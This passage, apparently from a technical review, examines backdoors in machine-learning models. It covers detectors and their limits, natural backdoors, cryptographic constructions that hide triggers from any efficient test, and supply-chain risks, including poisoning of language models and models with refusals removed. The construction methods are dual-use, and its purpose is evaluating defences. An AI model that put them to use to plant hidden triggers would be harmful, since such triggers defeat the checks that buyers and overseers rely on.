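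The first step depends on adversarial training, because changing an image in this way produces recognisable shapes only if the network is robust. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, AEGIS found two clusters in every class and did not detect the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, lists this reliance on robust networks as the method's limitation, but it matters little to someone who is buying a robust model. The review also describes detectors that learn from large collections of clean and backdoored example networks. Training such a collection would be slow here, since Soremekun and colleagues needed about 25 hours on average to train one robust network and less than an hour for an ordinary one.

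The two versions of the paper give different accuracy figures because they count different things. The 2020 version reports that AEGIS was right in 70 of 72 cases, but each case was a combination of a network and detector settings, and only six networks were backdoored, all with visible triggers. In 54 of the cases, the researchers varied how far step 1 could move an image. For CIFAR-10 the limit ranged from 300 to 700, but no two CIFAR-10 images are more than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart on the scale where the training budget was 0.5. Most of these cases were therefore probably little more than repeats of the same test.

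The latest version, from 2023, counts detections by network. It adds six networks with invisible triggers and reports that AEGIS detected 11 of 12, including all six with visible triggers. This is the better figure, but it is somewhat generous, because AEGIS identified the correct target class in only four of the six networks with invisible triggers. The fifth seems to count as detected only because AEGIS flagged the wrong class. AEGIS also flagged six of the 54 innocent classes in these six networks.

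AEGIS raised no alarm on the three clean robust networks, one for each dataset. Three is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean networks would pass this test one time in eight. AEGIS's results also vary between runs. It found the backdoor in 27 of 30 repeated runs on the networks with visible triggers, and Soremekun and colleagues recommend running it more than once. When they replaced t-SNE with the simpler principal component analysis, AEGIS missed both backdoors they tried. This dependence on t-SNE is a weakness because t-SNE can show clusters that don't exist in the original data.

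The method also assumes that the images in each clean class are fairly similar. A class such as "not a dog" could contain cats, horses and rats, which could produce extra clusters without any poisoning. The user can check for this by mapping the training images first, but needs a clean copy of them. Soremekun and colleagues therefore warn that AEGIS may not suit a model downloaded from a third party. The problem is smaller if the model was trained on a public dataset that the user can get from its original source. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about AEGIS could train the network to represent triggered images in the same way as clean ones.

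All twelve backdoors used dirty labels. The clean-label sticker that adversarial training made so effective in Weng and colleagues' experiments would be a harder test. Its poisoned pictures actually belong to the target class, so their features might not form a separate cluster.

### Newer detectors

The evidence for TRODO, the scanner that Mirzaei and colleagues tested on adversarially trained networks, is stronger than the evidence for AEGIS because they tested it against a wider range of attacks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs no images. It applies to transformers that divide a picture into small tiles and pass information between them. The method looks for an unusually direct route from an early layer to one class, which a backdoor may create. Each class has a row of weights $c_i$ in the network's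 final layer. For each class, the method counts how many values in $|c_i^\top W|$ exceed a threshold, where $W$ stands for the output weights of the early layers. It flags the class with the highest count if that count exceeds the second-highest by more than three times the spread among the remaining classes.

The method takes about a minute per network. It easily detected backdoors with two subtle triggers, one that slightly warps the picture and one that reduces its range of colours, but it failed to detect those triggered by patches. Karayalçin and colleagues used standard transformers from a public collection of backdoored models, so their results do not show how well it would work on adversarially trained networks. They also expect that an attacker with full control of training could evade it fairly easily.

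### Filtering the data and repairing the network

Weng and colleagues tested defences on robust networks, starting with two methods that look for poisoned images in the training data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both train a network on the suspect data and record its hidden-layer outputs for every image in a class. Spectral signatures removes the images whose outputs lie furthest from the average. Activation clustering divides the images into two groups and removes the more suspicious one. The developer then trains a new network on the remaining data.

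Weng and colleagues made the task easier by giving spectral signatures the target class and making activation clustering remove the group that actually contained more poisoned images. Both methods still failed on the clean-label sticker when the network was adversarially trained. The table gives the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that were poisoned. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which lets readers calculate the share expected from removing target-class images at random.

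| Training data poisoned | Random removal | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.6% | 9.59% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5.2% | 5.01% |

Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures did better than chance on the adversarially trained networks. On ordinary networks with dirty-label stickers, activation clustering scored 100% at the two higher poisoning rates, while spectral signatures scored 81.6% and 24.4%. But the two cases differ in both training method and labels, and mislabelled images are easier to spot anyway, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training caused the failure.

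Weng and colleagues got much better results by using trigger inversion to repair the trained network. They reconstructed possible triggers with Neural Cleanse, added them to randomly labelled images, and briefly trained the network further on these. The trigger no longer predicted any class, so the network learned to ignore it.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary training, dirty labels: before → after repair | Adversarial training, clean labels: before → after repair |
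|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sticker | 100% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, complex watermark | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
| ImageNet, sticker | 98.1% → 2.3% | 65.4% → 1.1% |
| ImageNet, complex watermark | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

The repair worked well on stickers in both kinds of network, but on the watermark it worked much better after adversarial training. The pattern that Weng and colleagues reconstructed from the robust ImageNet network roughly resembled the real watermark. This fits their view that robust networks rely on shapes a person can see, which would make the trigger easier to recover from the gradients.

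The labels again differ between the two columns. A clean-label trigger only reinforces what the image already shows, so the network may learn a weaker association between trigger and label and lose it more easily in further training. A fairer test would use the same labels for both networks and add a control that gets the same further training without the reconstructed trigger.

These results are compatible with those of Soremekun and colleagues, who found that inversion failed on a robust network, because the two groups measured different things. Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor only if the patch it finds for the target class is much smaller than those for the other classes. Repairing the network only requires a patch close enough to the real trigger, whatever the size of the other patches. Inversion could therefore recover the trigger almost perfectly and still fail to detect the backdoor,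 if several other classes had equally small patches.

This resolves the logical conflict, but nobody has shown that it explains the results. The two groups used different triggers, labels, budgets and versions of the search. It would help to run both tests on the same robust networks, recording the anomaly index before repair and the backdoor's success rate afterwards.

In the meantime, a buyer could repair a robust network without first determining whether it contains a backdoor. This would require some clean data and computing time, and the buyer would have to measure robust accuracy again because further training may reduce it. Even if the reconstructed trigger no longer worked, the backdoor might remain, since other patterns can activate a backdoor after its original trigger stops working.

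### Natural backdoors in clean networks

Inversion can find a small, effective patch that nobody planted. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 downloaded models that they regarded as clean and found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every model. In one ordinary ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. A planted trigger that they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

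The total of 315 relies on a broad definition that includes replacing half of a picture with half of another, but small patches were common too. In 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the best patch succeeded between 76% and 96% of the time. This contradicts the claim by Soremekun and colleagues that effective patches for innocent classes are unique to robust networks. Tao and colleagues' patches probably worked on ordinary networks because each was optimised over 100 images, whereas each of Soremekun and colleagues' frog squares came from a single image.

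They also tested five ImageNet networks that other researchers had adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. At small budgets, they consistently found patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time and were no larger than a typical planted trigger. At a budget of 5, the patch had to be larger than a typical trigger, but that network's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network of the same design.

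The patches worked because they were far outside the training budget. A 22×22 patch, about the size of the one in the ordinary ImageNet network, changes 1,452 colour values. If each changes by half the possible range, the L2 distance is about 19, compared with a training budget of 5. It is therefore a little surprising that the training affected the patches at all. Perhaps a network that relies on larger features also needs a larger patch to change its answer.

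Adversarial training with a larger budget did not consistently give more protection against changes to a picture's overall style, such as those a photo filter makes. The most effective style change succeeded 20% of the time on the network trained with a budget of 1, but 60% of the time on the one trained with a budget of 3.

Natural backdoors can mislead Neural Cleanse in two ways. If one class in a clean network has a much smaller patch than the others, Neural Cleanse raises a false alarm. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on the Ex-Ray detector, which found that natural backdoors cause many such alarms. If many classes have small patches of varying sizes, Neural Cleanse can miss a planted backdoor. In the earlier example, the attacker's 12-pixel patch had an index of 8.1. If natural patches reduced the median size to 30 pixels and raised the MAD to 10, the same patch would have an index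 of only 18 / 14.8 ≈ 1.2.

Tao and colleagues do not regard these alarms as false, because their definition of a backdoor ignores who made it. A model $f$ has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and there is a transformation $g$ such that

$$f(g(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \ \text{ for most } x, \qquad \Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big) \le \beta$$

The function $h$ describes the picture, for example by its pixels or its style, and $\Phi$ measures how much that description has changed. The limit $\beta$ is meant to keep the picture recognisable to a person. This definition makes sense for someone who only wants to know whether an attacker can control the model. But it also means that nearly every network has a backdoor, and a larger $\beta$ makes more changes count as backdoors.

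A buyer also needs to know whether the supplier is trustworthy, so reserving the word "backdoor" for behaviour that somebody planted is useful. Natural patches pose a different practical risk too, because an attacker has to search for one, usually with access to the weights, and must accept whatever pattern the search produces.

A buyer can help distinguish a natural backdoor from a planted one by testing the recovered patch on other networks. Tao and colleagues optimised natural patches and style changes on three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at once and found that most also worked more than 70% of the time on five networks with other designs. They concluded that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset. A planted trigger should have little effect on a clean network from an unrelated supplier. If a patch works only on the purchased model, the buyer has reason to suspect tampering. This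 isn't proof, because a patch optimised on a single network may transfer less well. The comparison networks should also have similar adversarial training, since robust and ordinary networks respond to different patterns.

The repair works regardless of where the patch came from. Tao and colleagues retrained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on patches generated during training. The success rate of the best natural patch fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. Attacks that replaced half the picture still succeeded every time after retraining.

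## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, there are backdoors that no efficient trigger search can find, including any search invented in the future. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for two kinds of backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back, so the company can't easily hide poor accuracy. But the company can build in a mechanism that approves anyone who changes a few tiny details, such as the least significant bits of the requested amount. It could then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that makes these changes. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether any test would let the bank detect the mechanism.

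### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the attack with three procedures. Train is the honest one. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that answers +1 or −1. Backdoor takes the same examples and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite answer:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

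The change can differ for every input, unlike a fixed patch. The distance $\gamma$ can also be small, so the trigger may be no larger than the perturbations a robustness test allows.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ raises the alarm almost equally often on both classifiers:

$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \le \text{negligible in } n$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a signature. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, and a quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. The tester can only query the classifier under the black-box definition of undetectability, but can also read every weight under the white-box definition. Both definitions compare the backdoored classifier with the output of one particular honest training method, so a backdoor that is undetectable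 among networks of one type may be detectable among others.

Non-replicability, a separate property, means that seeing many triggered inputs does not make someone better at producing new ones. Because ordinary networks already have adversarial examples, the definition compares two attackers. Both have the network, but one can also request triggered versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if this attacker has almost the same chance of producing a new adversarial example as the other.

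### A backdoor that needs a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple backdoor. The network divides its input values into $n$ groups and checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. If the results match a secret string of $n$ bits, the network outputs the answer encoded in another input value instead of its normal answer. The attacker can trigger the backdoor by changing the sign of at most one value per group, while a given input triggers it by accident with probability $2^{-n}$. However, the network has to contain the secret string, so anyone who reads the weights can trigger the backdoor too.

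A digital signature avoids this problem. Signature schemes use a private key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. Someone who has only the public key cannot feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. The attacker can therefore put the public key in the network and keep the private one:

1. The attacker divides each input into three parts: $w$, which holds most of the content, a single bit $y$ for the desired answer, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature.
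2. Next to the original classifier $h$, the attacker adds a circuit that checks whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $w$ and $y$.
3. To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$, signs $w$ and $y$ together, and writes the signature into $\sigma$.

The new classifier is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if the signature is valid} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

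An $n$-bit signature changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. The proof uses inputs made of bits, but the method adapts easily to other inputs. Suppose an attacker hides a 512-bit signature and the answer bit in the lowest bits of 513 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. No value changes by more than one level, compared with the usual L∞ budget of 8. The L2 distance is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{513}}{255} \approx 0.089$$

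compared with a usual budget of 0.5. Under the strict definition, this network has a robust accuracy of zero at both budgets, because the attacker can choose the answer for every image. An evaluator would still measure the same robust accuracy as for the original network.

PGD fails because no image that the search tries contains a valid signature, so the circuit's output never changes and contributes nothing to the gradient. A better search would not help, because any efficient method that found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ would have found a valid signature without the private key, which the signature scheme is designed to prevent. This applies to AutoAttack and to any efficient future attack, even if the attacker can read the weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

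However, reading the weights would reveal the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues show that four layers are enough for some signature schemes, but they do not prove that such a circuit would look like part of a naturally trained network, so they claim only black-box undetectability. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so a bank employee who had collected thousands of "cleaned" applications could not make another.

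### Further training may leave it intact

Further training by the buyer does not disrupt most natural versions of the signature backdoor. The buyer has no validly signed inputs, so small changes to the circuit's weights do not affect the loss, and gradient descent does not change them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect any network from gradient descent. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a final unit that outputs their majority answer. Changing any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. Every gradient is therefore exactly zero, and gradient descent never changes the network.

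A buyer would notice this version, because training has no effect on it. The proof also does not cover methods that change many weights at once without following a gradient, such as adding random noise to all of them.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who can read every weight. It uses random Fourier features, an older method for training networks with a single hidden layer:

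$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The product $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies each input value by the matching number in $g_i$ and adds up the results. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$.

The attacker chooses a secret vector $s$ and draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is always almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding $s$ to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i = 0.1$ and $\langle g_i, s\rangle = 3.5$, adding $s$ raises 0.1 to 3.6 and changes the cosine from 0.81 to −0.81. The weighted sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, whatever the weights are.

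The attacker can therefore run the rest of the training honestly on the buyer's data. They can even use a method that produces certifiably robust weights for the final layer. A buyer who checked every step of the computation but not the source of the random numbers would accept the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient detector can find the backdoor from the weights, even one that looks for unusual statistical patterns. The paper also gives a similar construction for random networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

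This kind of backdoor is easy to copy because the trigger is always $s$. Anyone who obtains an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other and use the result on any other input.

The guarantee also applies only to large enough inputs. For an input with $d$ values, the trigger changes about $d^{1/c}$ of them, where $c$ is a whole number the attacker chooses. The hidden lattice problem has one dimension for each changed value, and lattice problems with few dimensions are easy to solve. If $c$ is 2, a CIFAR-10 image gives a problem with only about 55 dimensions, and a problem with 500 dimensions would need 250,000 input values, or a colour image of about 290×290 pixels.

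### What this means for certifying robustness

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Their argument has four premises:

1. Honest training returns a network with no adversarial examples within distance $\gamma$.
2. An attacker can return a network in which every input has an adversarial example within $\gamma$.
3. No efficient test can tell the attacker's network from the honest one.
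4. The certifier is efficient and sound, meaning that it almost never approves a network that has adversarial examples within $\gamma$.

The second and fourth premises imply that the certifier almost never approves the backdoored network. The third implies that it approves the honest network about equally often, since otherwise its verdicts could be used to distinguish the two networks. So it almost never approves the honest network either, even though that network is robust. The argument doesn't depend on how the certifier works, so it would also apply to future certifiers.

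The reasoning is valid, but the Fourier construction doesn't satisfy the first premise, which describes an ideal training method. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an attacker without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the key provides. The same method must work on honest Fourier networks, or it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. The honest networks are therefore not robust at the relevant distance, and a certifier is right not to approve them.

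Bogdanov and colleagues do not explain why the backdoor is so weak, but the formula suggests a reason. If someone moves an input by a distance of 1 in any direction, the correlation between the old and new cosines is about

$$e^{-2\pi^2} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

The network's answer after such a step is probably almost unrelated to its answer before. The secret vector has length at least 2, so a shorter random step may work as well.

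The signature construction can start from a robust network, so it satisfies the first premise if such a network exists. But it satisfies the third premise only for testers who cannot read the weights. A certifier that analyses the weights might certify the original network but not the backdoored one, because of the added circuit. So neither construction completes the argument against white-box certifiers of a robust network.

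Conversely, suppose an efficient, sound certifier usually approves a large share of test inputs on honest networks. A backdoor that worked on every input within the certified radius would reduce this share to zero, and the drop would make the backdoor detectable for that training method.

Such certificates exist, for example for Weng and colleagues' digit classifier, and they cover even changes that only the holder of a secret key could find. If an image is certified at an L∞ budget of 8 levels, a signature hidden in its lowest bits cannot change its class. The buyer does not need to trust the supplier, because the proof depends only on the delivered weights.

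A certifier can also check inputs as they arrive. If an attacker has changed an image's class with a small trigger, the model classifies the nearby original differently, so the triggered image cannot be certified at a radius that reaches it. But many harmless images will also fail certification, and an attacker can still use triggers outside the radius, such as the sticker in Weng and colleagues' certified network.

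### Different inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues planted a backdoor in deep networks. Adding its trigger changes the input but leaves the output nearly the same, so someone could use it to make a system treat an altered picture as the original.

The networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix $A$ of normally distributed random numbers and reduces $n$ input values to a smaller number, $m$. Training doesn't change this layer.
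- The later layers have bounded sensitivity in both directions, so they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the colour values in an image file.

The attacker chooses a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws the random numbers in $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. The rest of the training is honest. For any input $x$,

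$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for both inputs. Adding $z$ once changes each colour value by just one level, which a person would hardly notice. But a multiple such as $20z$ also has little effect on the output, so the attacker can make visible changes.

Perturbation tests check whether small input changes can alter the output a lot, so they are not designed to find this backdoor, in which a larger change hardly alters the output. A network could have a valid robustness certificate for every test image and still contain the backdoor. Other researchers use the same kind of limit on the later layers' sensitivity to make networks more robust.

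Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much the key helps by its strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output difference for the key holder}}$$

A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage. The Fourier backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1 on a corresponding measure. The main theorem of the 2026 paper states that an attacker can modify any efficient training method that meets the three constraints so that

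$$\text{distance} \le \tilde O\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big), \qquad \text{strength} \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}\right)$$

The distance here is the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks, the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart. The bound applies even to tests with unlimited computing time, so Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable. The quantity $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances, and the tildes hide logarithmic factors.

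The theorem is strongest when the first layer compresses its input heavily. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If the first layer reduces them to 388, then $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.05 and $2^{n/m}$ is about $2^{388}$, which leaves plenty of room for the other factors.

The paper's demonstration on Fashion-MNIST is much smaller, with 784 inputs reduced to 256. There $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, and $2^{n/m}/\sqrt{nm}$ is about 0.02 even before dividing by $\beta$, so the theorem guarantees very little. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that has a small advantage and sums the squares of the entries of $A$. In a network this size, the backdoor lowers the sum by about 256 on average, while chance moves it by about 634. If half the networks were backdoored, the test would be right about 58% of the time.

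The demonstration shows that the backdoor can work in a useful network. This network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate. The embedding of one boot picture was much closer to that of its backdoored version than to that of a different boot. In a separate test, the attacker's vector made the length of $Az$ about $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms got it down only to between 0.03 and 0.13. However, these backdoors were stronger than the theorem's statistical guarantee allows. The researchers think that efficient tests would still miss them, but leave the proof to future work.

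Few downloaded image classifiers start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input. An ordinary classifier also ends by reducing many features to a few class scores, which breaks the second constraint, so the demonstration used embeddings. The result matters mainly as evidence that deep networks can have strong hidden weaknesses that robustness tests don't cover. An honest supplier could also use the construction to prove that they trained a model, since only they would know $z$.

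### Attempts on pretrained classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 apply similar ideas to networks that people download. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered the final, fully connected layers of trained image classifiers. They first optimised a trigger that changes no colour value by more than 24 levels and shifts the network's hidden features in a secret direction that involves only a few of those features. They then strengthened the final layers' response to this direction and added random noise to hide the change.

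They tested three types of network on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). ViT is a vision transformer. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
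| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three detectors had trouble finding the backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Since they count every difference as positive, chance alone would produce an average above zero. The totals across all nine settings are easier to interpret:

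| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE (searches hidden features) | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN (searches inputs and features) | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE gave no useful information. UNICORN may have picked up a weak signal.

The proof of undetectability relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. It compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has the same random noise but no backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this copy is clean because the noise is too weak to change its answers on most inputs. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such a copy is no longer a naturally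 trained network. A buyer with access to the original file could also compare it with the backdoored one and ask why noise had been added.

A bigger problem with applying the proof to these experiments is that the backdoor often lowers accuracy noticeably. On CIFAR-10, the noisy clean copy of ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Measuring accuracy would therefore tell most of them apart, although the theorem covers every efficient test. The theorem shows only that a test's advantage approaches zero as the layers become wider, so these results don't contradict it, but they do mean that the backdoor can often be detected at this network's width. A buyer would need to know the original accuracy to use this test, and for ViT on CIFAR-10 the difference is only 0.2 points.

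Further training weakened the backdoor much more in some models than in others. Choudhary and colleagues trained the altered layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time in ConvNet and ViT. In ResNet-18, its success rate fell to 40.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% on SVHN. The theorem on gradient descent does not cover this construction.

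Eggen and colleagues used a direction that the network had already learned. Any classifier that can distinguish ships from trucks must represent the difference somewhere in its hidden features. They found such a direction for each pair of classes, strengthened it in a layer near the output, and optimised a trigger that pushes images along it. To measure the backdoor's effect, they also tried the same trigger on the clean network:

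| Network and classes | Trigger success, clean network | Trigger success, backdoored network | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
| ResNet-18, ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% |
| ViT, basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
| ViT, automobile → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |

The backdoor made a large difference in the first three cases. In the last, the trigger worked nearly as well without the backdoor, so the trigger was mostly an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of network and classes. Other defences sometimes helped. Limiting the size of the weights reduced one backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35%, and removing little-used weights reduced another's from 98% to 44%.

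Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can detect their change, but they have no proof. They also assume that the tester has no clean version of the model and cannot train one. The classifiers in both papers were trained in the ordinary way, so neither paper shows that these backdoors can coexist with a good robustness score.

### What the proofs assume

Except for Bogdanov and colleagues' statistical bound, all the proofs of undetectability depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

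| Backdoor | Who cannot detect it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | efficient testers who can only query | one-way functions exist |
| Fourier features | efficient testers who can read the weights | lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU network | efficient testers who can read the weights | sparse PCA is hard |
| Fixed random first layer | any tester, apart from a small advantage | none for undetectability; lattice problems are hard for outsiders' inability to copy its effect |
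| Altered final layers | efficient testers comparing it with a noisy copy | sparse PCA is hard |

A fast algorithm for lattice problems would invalidate the proof that the Fourier backdoor is undetectable, and might provide a way to detect it. A network with the fixed-layer backdoor would still be statistically close to an honest one, but outsiders might then be able to find different inputs with nearly equal outputs in both honest and backdoored networks.

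Bogdanov and colleagues defend the lattice assumptions by noting that cryptographers scrutinized them extensively while choosing standards to withstand quantum computers. That scrutiny is a good reason for confidence, but it doesn't prove the assumptions, and new cryptanalysis could undermine them. Sparse PCA already gives a weaker guarantee because, as Choudhary and colleagues note, known algorithms for it are faster than exhaustive search, which rules out the negligible advantage that cryptographers usually require.

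### Verified training and smoothing

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor can try to prevent one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training method correctly. This would rule out an added signature circuit or later changes to the weights. But the Fourier backdoor would get past this check, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that the training method uses.

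The buyer therefore also needs certified randomness. The buyer can supply the random numbers or require the supplier to prove that it drew them properly. Several servers could also generate the numbers together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Any of these methods would also prevent the supplier from choosing the matrix in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also works only if the buyer can specify the training method and data, and needs the supplier only for computing power. A buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check. The proof also would not reveal poisoned images in the agreed dataset, since the supplier could train on them exactly as instructed.

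For a model that already exists, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a form of randomized smoothing during use. Suppose the network gives a score between −1 and 1, and the sign determines the class. The buyer averages the scores of many noisy copies of the input:

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\tilde h(x+t)\big], \qquad |\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here $t$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound holds for any network, including one that an attacker designed, so the buyer does not need to find the backdoor. The buyer can then measure whether the smoothed network is still accurate enough.

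The constant $e\sqrt2 \approx 3.84$ is generous, and a sharper calculation for normal noise gives about 0.8. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the signature trigger at distance 0.089 could change the average score by at most

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.089}{0.25} \approx 0.28$$

so it could not alter any decision whose score was further than that from zero. For an opaque 3×3 patch at distance 2.6, the bound is about 8.3. Scores can differ by at most 2, so this guarantees nothing.

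Smoothing works only if the buyer can limit the size of the trigger. More noise covers larger triggers but lowers accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger and add an error-correcting code, which lets the network recover the signature despite the noise.

Smoothing would not remove Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, even with unlimited noise. Smoothing prevents similar inputs from having very different outputs, but this backdoor gives two different inputs nearly the same output. Adding the same noise to both inputs leaves their outputs nearly equal, so their averaged outputs are nearly equal too.

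## Downloaded models and backdoors that survive adaptation

The cryptographic proofs consider a network that goes straight from a supplier to a buyer. In practice, one organisation often trains a model, other people modify it and upload their own versions, and the user trains one of those versions again for a particular task. Anyone who handles the model before the user could plant a backdoor, and the user's own training may not remove it. Some backdoors start working only after that training.

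### From training data to deployment

| Step | Who could tamper | What the next user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | anyone whose pictures or text end up in the dataset | often nothing |
| Training | the maker, an employee or a contractor | the weights and whatever the maker reports |
| Publishing | the maker, or someone who takes over the account | the files, a description and sometimes a signature |
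| Modifying | anyone who uploads an altered copy | new weights and the uploader's description |
| Adapting | the user's staff, or whoever supplies the new data | the whole process, if the user keeps records |
| Deploying | anyone who can replace the files or send inputs | inputs and outputs |

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one trained on over 20 times more data. Users who download an open-weight model can seldom look for such documents. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, point out that the makers of these models mostly do not disclose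 their training data.

After a model is published, people fine-tune it for special tasks, merge it with other models, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Some remove its tendency to refuse requests and upload the result as an "abliterated" model. A user who has the original file can see that the weights differ, but every legitimate modification changes them too, so a difference doesn't show that someone added a backdoor.

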